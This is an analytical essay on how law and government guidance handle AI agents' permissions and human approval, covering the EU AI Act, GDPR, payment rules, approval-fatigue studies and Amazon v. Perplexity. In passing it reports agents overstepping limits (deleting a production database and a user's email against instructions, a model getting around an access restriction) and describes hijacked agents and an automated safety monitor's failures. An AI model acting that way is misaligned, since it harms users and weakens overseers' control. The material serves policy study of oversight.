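Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest EU law comes to a general rule on overseeing AI, but it doesn't require approval of individual actions. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). An agent with a good stop button might meet these requirements even if its overseer notices an action only after the agent has taken it.

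The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check how many people confirmed the match, but the rule doesn't specify what they must see before doing so.

The requirement for two people to verify a match is also weaker than it sounds. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the two can come from the same organisation and can include the person operating the system. According to an unofficial copy of Article 14, the requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match could do great harm, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

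None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most email assistants and coding agents, because they are not high-risk systems under the Act.

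Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human involvement. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention.

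Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company might be able to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. European data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines from 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

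By analogy, an agent that ranks job applicants might be making the decision itself if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking. A court could then look at what the approver does in practice, not just whether an approval step exists. This reading extends the ruling, which concerned two separate organisations.

Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. A hijacked assistant that forwards private mail or deletes a database hasn't made such a decision, so most cases of excessive agency fall outside the article.

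### Payments as a model of precise approval

EU payment law contains a much more exact approval rule. Under the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a customer who pays online usually has to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. Technical standards from 2018 then tie the approval to one payment:

1. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee.
2. The customer's approval produces a code specific to that amount and payee.
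3. The bank accepts the code only for that payment.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

If a customer approves amount *x* to payee *p*, the approval covers a payment of *x*′ to *p*′ only when

*x*′ = *x* and *p*′ = *p*

If a bookkeeper approves a €240 payment to a supplier and a hijacked agent then changes the destination account, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment.

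The rule also lets a bank skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until they total more than €100 or there have been five in a row since the last check. The bank chooses which limit to apply. Without a limit, an agent could make a hundred unauthenticated payments of €30.

Deployers could apply the same principle to other actions. Approval of an email could cover one recipient, one text and one set of attachments, and approval of a deletion could cover a fixed list of files. Approval of a command like "python3 setup.py" would also have to cover the contents of setup.py, because someone can change the file without changing the command.

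Many agents use much looser approvals. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a user can permanently approve a shell command for a project or a type of command. Tencent adds a check that can require new approval if a later command looks suspicious, such as a familiar download with an extra instruction attached. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings quietly widen what the user trusts.

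Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, has a human approve limits for its payroll agent rather than each payment. Each month the human resources director authorises certain employee records, expense limits and a ceiling for the total transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, but an overpayment to one employee could still fit within the margin.

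Tying approval to a specific payment ensures only that the bank makes the payment the customer approved. The finance worker in OWASP's example, who approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant says it passed the checks, would complete all four steps, so the rule still depends on how carefully people review a payment before approving it.

### How carefully people approve

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted it.

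Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

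Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. It concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. An official can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person can take the blame when it fails.

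Coding agents now provide data on approval at a much larger scale. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high acceptance rates don't prove carelessness.

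Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing to lose, so developers working on real projects are probably more careful than they were. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

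Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Many developers evidently review the finished code carefully but not some of the actions that produce it, though a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

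Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. People who use agents more may hear about more problems, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The sample isn't representative, but the result gives regulators little reason to expect warnings and training to be enough.

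People do better in some settings. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They read short, plain descriptions and made only 18 decisions, which may explain part of the gap between them and Anthropic's testers. They may also have been more vigilant than the 59.6% suggests, because 88% of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport that many probably found useful.

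### Can better design prevent rubber-stamping?

Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that people who must approve many decisions will make each one quickly, and asked how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". They suggested minimum review times as one possibility. These are easy to enforce, but they don't ensure that reviewers read what they approve.

A more popular answer is to ask for approval less often and at better moments. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more closely, or they may have more preferences about a plan than about a command. Shavit and colleagues suggest letting users review less serious actions afterwards in a log, if those actions are easier to reverse.

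Yan tested one way of reducing the number of requests, but it let more overreach through. A second group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching requests, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action.

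Yan's experiment can't show why. Perhaps people who wrote rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. In any case, a law that only limited the number of approval requests could make oversight worse.

The best moments to ask for approval may also differ from those a legislator would choose. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A rule based on impact would miss many of the moments when users most want to intervene. But 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, so users and regulators would agree on some cases.

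Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from such approvals to stop asking would be acting without the user's considered consent.

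IMDA's answer is to monitor the approvers. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since low rates and short times may be signs of rubber-stamping. Response times are useful, because nobody can assess a long script in one second. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If a share *h* of requests is harmful, and a reviewer rejects a share *d* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the overall rejection rate is

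*r* = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*

If 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who catches all of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest rejects about 3% of requests overall. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random has about the same rejection rate but misses nearly all the harmful ones.

A deployer can tell the two apart by planting a harmless request that looks dangerous and recording whether the reviewer stops it, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A regulator could ask for the results. Green proposes something similar for governments, which would have to show evidence that human oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and then submit that evidence for public review.

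The last answer is to rely less on people. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the experiment (89.0%), and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would therefore have blocked 943 commands (89.6%). If these results hold outside the laboratory, a law that required a person to approve every shell command, and didn't accept an automated check instead, would make coding agents more dangerous.

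Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check is better than constant approval requests, but notes that the check still let through 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. Willison also doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks like an ordinary part of running a project's tests. This is a reason to limit the data and tools the agent can reach, whoever approves its actions.

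OWASP advises that a person should approve high-impact actions, so an automated check alone would not satisfy its advice. How well a check could replace that person depends partly on how independent it is of the agent. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This is an important form of independence, because the agent can't use them to get an action approved. However, Anthropic makes both models, which makes the check less independent.

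In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude Code going too far, the check missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Whether the user agreed is the one question a tired user can still answer better than the software. A legal requirement for human approval therefore makes most sense for the few actions where the user's agreement matters most. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

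## Who the rules should bind: developers, deployers or users

A developer usually finishes training a model before anyone connects it to a mailbox. The company that builds an email assistant chooses the connector, a customer's IT department approves the login, and the user may later add a calendar or a bank account. A legal limit on permissions would therefore mostly have to bind people other than the developer. But the developer is best placed to know how reliable the model is and how good at getting past restrictions.

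### Who could have prevented the plane ticket

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties: the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer broadly sets what the model can do. The deployer chooses its standing instructions, tools and user interface. The user starts a session and gives the agent a goal. Companies can share a role, and one company can have several roles. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's tools, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with that company.

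In the paper's hypothetical example, an assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan instead of supplies for baking, and the user notices too late for a refund. The table lists the precautions the paper suggests and a likely drawback of each.

| Party | Possible precaution | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Make the model follow users' goals more reliably | Some mistakes will remain |
| Deployer | Require approval before the agent acts | Users may approve without reading |
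| User | Refuse to let an unreliable agent buy things | Users may not know how unreliable it is |
| Airline | Require a person to confirm the purchase | The airline may not be able to tell a person from an agent |

Since any of the four could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want the rules to encourage the precautions that reduce harm most efficiently. They also want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

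A simple calculation shows what "efficiently" might mean. Suppose an agent makes a bad purchase with probability *p*, the purchase wastes an amount *L*, and a confirmation step catches a share *d* of bad purchases. If the step costs *c* each time, it is worth having when

*pdL* > *c*

If an agent makes one bad purchase in 1,000, each bad purchase loses €1,000, and asking the user to confirm catches half of them, the confirmation step saves an average of €0.50 per purchase. It takes ten seconds of the user's time, which costs about €0.06 at €20 an hour, so the deployer clearly should add it. If the agent errs only once in 100,000 purchases, the saving falls to half a cent and the step is no longer worth the time. The deployer is the one who can add the step, but whether it is worth adding depends on the agent's error rate, which the developer may know better.

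Whom the rules should bind also depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility, whereas with a consumer diagnostic app, the company behind it might bear more.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses some of the same words differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A software company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model is a deployer in OpenAI's terms but a provider under the Act. A law firm that buys the assistant for its staff is a deployer under the Act, but someone who uses it only for personal purposes is not.

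Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and not until December 2027 at the earliest. The provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it, as Article 14 requires. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

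Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider. If the law firm adapts a general assistant to rank job applicants, it gives the system a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help the firm, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment spells out this help: technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

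Under this part of Article 25, a firm can take on new duties by changing a system's purpose, but not by expanding its permissions alone. Suppose the firm instead lets the assistant pay anyone from its clients' account. The assistant becomes far more dangerous, but the firm takes on no new duties because paying bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. They argue that an agent's risks grow as it gains tools and permissions, which may have little to do with its stated purpose, but the legal duties attached to it don't grow with those risks.

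The European Commission has partly addressed a related problem, that a provider might avoid the high-risk rules by disclaiming high-risk uses. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would leave more responsibility with companies that sell general-purpose agents and less with their customers.

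The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of systems and models cover them. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

### What model providers owe

Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give companies that build on them the information they need. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and it says the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

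A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Providers of these models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model with tools attached and over sequences of actions, and restrict or withhold it if the risk is unacceptable. These duties come closer than any others in the Act to covering what a model could do regardless of its permissions. But they concern large-scale harm, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that wipes one company's files.

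In 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit, published an early analysis of how these rules fit agents. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes the analysis's proposal, in which model providers would map the general ways an agent could cause harm, companies further along the chain would work out more specific scenarios, and deployers might need only to fill in a form. All of them would have duties, but model providers would bear a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and money.

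Responsibility for some risks is unclear. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, note that the code doesn't settle whether model providers are responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact. Companies that make tools, such as the mail connector, are usually neither model providers nor system providers, so they are governed mostly by contracts rather than the Act. If a connector's maker adds write access in an update, it expands the agent's powers but may have no direct duty under the Act.

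### Who pays after the harm

The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue, so compensation depends on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies through national laws, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

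Under the Directive, an agent's manufacturer can be liable, and so can the maker of a defective component, which might include the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control. Liability is less clear when a user widens an agent's permissions, but a court would probably ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the change and made the product safe enough to handle it.

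But many typical harms from agents fall outside the Directive. It covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A student whose agent destroys the only copy of a thesis might have a claim, but a company that loses its production database would not. The Directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the plane ticket, or a leak of private email by itself.

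California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault.

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, AB 316 bars the agent's maker from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. The maker can still argue that the customer should never have given the agent the password. The law therefore prevents people from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle how they should share the blame. The court also doesn't have to decide how autonomous the agent was, which is one difficulty with a law based on autonomy.

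### OpenClaw and the user who sets the permissions

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers. The user picks the model, usually paying its developer for access, and decides which accounts, folders and add-on skills the agent can use. In OpenAI's terms, the user therefore does much of the deployer's job.

It is hard to hold anyone other than the user responsible under existing law. The AI Act exempts free, open-source systems from most of its duties unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, and a person who runs one at home for private purposes isn't a deployer. The Product Liability Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the agent forwards a friend's confidential messages to a stranger, the friend's best option may be to sue the user for ordinary negligence. A company that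 packages OpenClaw and sells it as a service would be in a different position because it acts commercially and can control the settings.

Making the user responsible is partly fair, because nobody else chose to connect the mailbox. But OpenClaw deleted a safety researcher's email after she had told it to confirm before acting. If a specialist can wrongly believe a safeguard is in place, most home users have little chance of setting one up correctly. IMDA, whose framework now includes a case study on OpenClaw, says organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. But the framework is aimed at organisations, and a home user may have only the project's documentation.

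The volunteers and companies that maintain open-source agents control the default settings. An agent that starts with read-only access and requires users to grant each further permission would protect people who never change the settings. Anyone can copy the code and alter the defaults, but most people probably wouldn't.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the website's permission

In OpenClaw's case, the user's right to grant access is fairly clear. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that has the user's authorisation but not the website's.

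Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products into the store. The Assistant didn't identify itself as an agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's lawyers, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites.

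Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in *Van Buren*, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's, though she had called it a close decision. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

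On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the Assistant is a tool rather than a person. The user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the Assistant but never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called the court's conclusion legally and technically right.

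In 2016 the same court had ruled the other way, holding the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

The ruling is deliberately narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers negligence. It also left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing the website. The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

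Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The dispute is now back in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

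Perplexity compares the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Both analogies are reasonable. The Assistant uses the customer's own account at the customer's request, as a browser does, but a company's servers work out how to carry out the order, as they do for a delivery app.

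Relying on contracts puts the customer in the wrong. Amazon's popup told Muse users that an unauthorised agent breached conditions that "our customers have agreed" to. But customers usually can't tell whether their agent identifies itself to websites, and they can't change it if it doesn't, while the company that makes the agent can do both. A duty to identify the agent would therefore work better if it bound that company, whoever the law says is "accessing" the site. The duty would not settle whether a shop should be free to refuse a customer's agent, which is as much a matter of competition as of security.

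### Who knows, who controls and who can be inspected

The cases suggest three questions for choosing whom to regulate.

| Party | What it knows best | What it controls | How easy it is to inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model's abilities and typical failures | Training, and access to models it hosts | Few companies, but testing takes rare expertise |
| Deployer | The tools, permissions and intended job | Tools, logins and approval steps | Good records, but a great many companies |
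| User | What they want done | What they connect and approve | Hardly possible at home |

For excessive permissions, the deployer is the best party to bind on all three counts: it knows what the agent is for, it can remove a permission without retraining the model, and its records show whether it did. When users choose the agent's connections, the deployer can still limit which ones the product offers.

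Deployers depend on information they may not get. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", because no single party knows or controls enough to manage the whole risk. A small company can check whether its agent has permission to delete files, but it can't easily find out how often the model misreads an instruction such as "tidy up". *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that under a fifth of agent developers publish formal safety policies and under a tenth report external safety tests. Binding deployers works only if their suppliers are also required to disclose more.

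Users should be able to accept risks to their own files, and only they know whether they wanted an agent to buy them a ticket to Japan. But this doesn't justify making them the main target of regulation, because they often can't judge the risks, and the people whose messages are in their mailboxes never agreed to them. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that US software companies have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks they had little practical control over.

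Developers are attractive to regulators because there are few of them. California and New York have passed laws that place duties on large developers. This avoids having to classify each system but misses capable agents from smaller companies. EU officials can investigate the providers of the most capable models and demand documents from them, but may not have enough staff to do it well. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, while METR, which focuses almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that METR pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles at the AI Office.

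The main objection to binding developers is that they can't foresee every use. A developer doesn't know that a law firm will connect its model to a client account, and being liable for that choice would push the developer to severely limit the model for everyone. This is a convincing objection to holding developers responsible for the permissions a model is given, but a much weaker one to holding them responsible for what it can do despite those permissions, as when OpenAI's long-running model got around a restriction on outside access.

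Let *G* be the actions that a deployer has granted, and *E* the further actions that the model can reach by getting around the barriers. The agent's real reach is

*G* ∪ *E*

The deployer can make *G* as small as the job allows. But *E* depends on the model, so a deployer that switches to a stronger model may enlarge *E* without changing any settings. The developer can test for this before release and train the model to stop when it meets a barrier. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that some risks are better handled once, in the model, than separately by every company that builds on it.

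*E* also depends on the barriers, so the developer can't be responsible for all of it. A deployer that leaves an administrator's password in a file the agent can read makes escape easy. One way to divide the responsibility is for the developer to test each model against standard barriers and publish which ones held. The deployer would then be responsible for an escape if it had used a weaker barrier than those, and the developer would be responsible if the model broke through a barrier that the developer had said would hold.

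## How government guidance has adopted the security categories, 2024 to 2026

Governments have begun to publish advice on agents, also mainly for deployers. Singapore issued a framework in January 2026, and six security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance in May. In October, US agencies added a set of practices aimed mainly at organisations that train and test the most capable agents. All three texts are non-binding. They recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, which is close to OWASP's definition of excessive permissions.

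Footnotes, reading lists and unusual terms are better evidence that officials took the idea from OWASP than a resemblance between their guidance and OWASP's. Similar guidance could also come from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described half a century earlier. It also matters whether governments adopted only vocabulary and safeguards, or also a test that can show when an agent has too much functionality, permission or autonomy.

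### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups and gives a hypothetical example of each.

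| Risk group | Example in the guidance | Closest idea in OWASP's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | Excessive permissions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on access decisions from start-up, so a compromised component can reach customers' accounts | Missing complete mediation |
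| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them | Excessive permissions |
| Structural | Agents pass vague subtasks to one another and accept each other's invented results | Compromised peer agents, in part |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment that goes wrong, and nobody can tell which one made the mistake | Logging |

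Autonomy has no group of its own, although the guidance discusses it throughout. The groups also overlap. The update agent deletes the logs because it can write to the whole file system and because it carries out the insider's request even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. An assessor could just as well file this failure under privilege.

The guidance's closest equivalent to excessive agency is "privilege compromise", which happens when an agent gains more access rights than its function needs. It results from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting or an accidentally inherited role, although the name suggests an attack. Examples include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. These cases are easy because hardly any description of either job would justify the access. The guidance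 doesn't explain how to determine an agent's "function" in harder cases, so the deployer still decides how much access is too much, as under OWASP's definition.

The safeguards are more precise than the definition. Deployers should limit access to the resources, operations and period that the job requires, and use credentials that expire when the job ends. The system should check authorisation on every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and they should run where they cannot write to the logs. An inspector could check most of these safeguards without deciding what the agent needs, for example by testing whether credentials expire when the job ends.

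The advice on approval is less precise. Under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (traffic that leaves the network). Egress is easy to observe, and requiring approval for it could stop an agent from leaking a password through a web address. But opening any web page also sends a request out, so requiring approval for all egress would constantly interrupt a research agent. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, this would make its user less careful about the requests that matter.

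The guidance accepts approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and calls for a person's approval as well when they are high. It does not define either level. As with separation of duty, several approvals add little protection if the agents share a model.

The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this rules out an assistant for almost any mailbox, since most contain something sensitive. This is the closest the guidance comes to a threshold, but the agencies do not define "low-risk". The restriction is also hard to reconcile with their advice on high-stakes actions, since an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never take such actions. The agencies may expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the guidance recommends.

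The guidance treats access and autonomy separately and recommends increasing both in phases. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, however, it blurred this distinction by presenting restricted access as a way of limiting autonomy. By that description, a read-only agent that runs all night without supervision would have little autonomy.

### What came from OWASP

The Five Eyes guidance explicitly recommends OWASP's material for modelling threats, and its reading list includes both the 2025 list for language models and the newer list for agents. It also includes the UK government's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI and a set of baseline requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. The agencies therefore present a volunteer project's lists as references alongside official ones, which gives OWASP's work more standing than OWASP claims for it in its disclaimer.

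The guidance also warns that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focus on language models and may miss attacks that only affect agents. This is a little unfair to OWASP, which had published a separate list for agents nearly five months earlier.

Other similarities are harder to trace. Singapore's IMDA also names "privilege compromise" as a common threat to agents, and cites an OWASP paper on threats in a footnote. The Five Eyes agencies may well have taken the term from the same paper, but they don't say so. "Rogue agents" appears in both OWASP's list for agents and the Five Eyes guidance, with a different emphasis. The guidance is concerned with agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas OWASP's examples include the Replit agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

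The guidance also seems to draw on academic work. It distinguishes agents by their underspecified objectives, autonomous action, goal-directed behaviour and long-term plans. Chan and colleagues proposed almost the same four properties in 2023, but with directness of impact instead of autonomous action.

### Singapore's risk factors

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from Singapore's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations. The first of the framework's four parts includes limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

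The framework tells deployers to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. For example, a coding assistant may not need a broad web search tool if it already has the latest software documentation. This resembles the test in European necessity cases of whether a less intrusive means would work as well. Comparing a tool with an alternative is more useful than just asking whether the agent needs it, because an inspector can check whether an alternative exists.

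IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and lists factors that affect each. It doesn't say when an agent's powers become excessive.

| Factors that affect severity | Factors that affect likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| How much error the field can tolerate | The agent's autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
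| Scope of the agent's actions | Supply or operation by an outside company (added in May) |
| Reversibility of those actions | Complexity of the whole system (added in May) |

Separating the severity of damage from its likelihood helps sort the security categories. An agent's tools and permissions mostly determine how much damage it can do, while its autonomy affects how likely that damage is. Following a fixed procedure makes an agent more predictable but doesn't reduce what it could delete if the procedure goes wrong.

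External access is in both columns because an outside system can feed the agent hostile instructions and can also receive stolen data. IMDA gives no scales and doesn't commit to multiplying likelihood by severity, but if they were multiplied, a connection that doubled both would quadruple the risk. Listing external access in both columns captures part of why combinations of permissions are dangerous.

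The factors added in May would be difficult to use in law. A system can count as complex because it has several agents that make decisions, because it has feedback loops, or because other factors combine, such as a complex task and high autonomy. In that last case, an assessor who had already counted task complexity and autonomy would count them twice. An assessor could much more easily establish whether an outside company supplies the agent, but this mainly affects how much the deployer can see and control, not what the agent can do.

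The email assistant is riskier because it handles private data, deals with strangers and sends messages that nobody can unsend. Its simple task and fixed procedure lower the risk. The framework has no rule for combining these factors, and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

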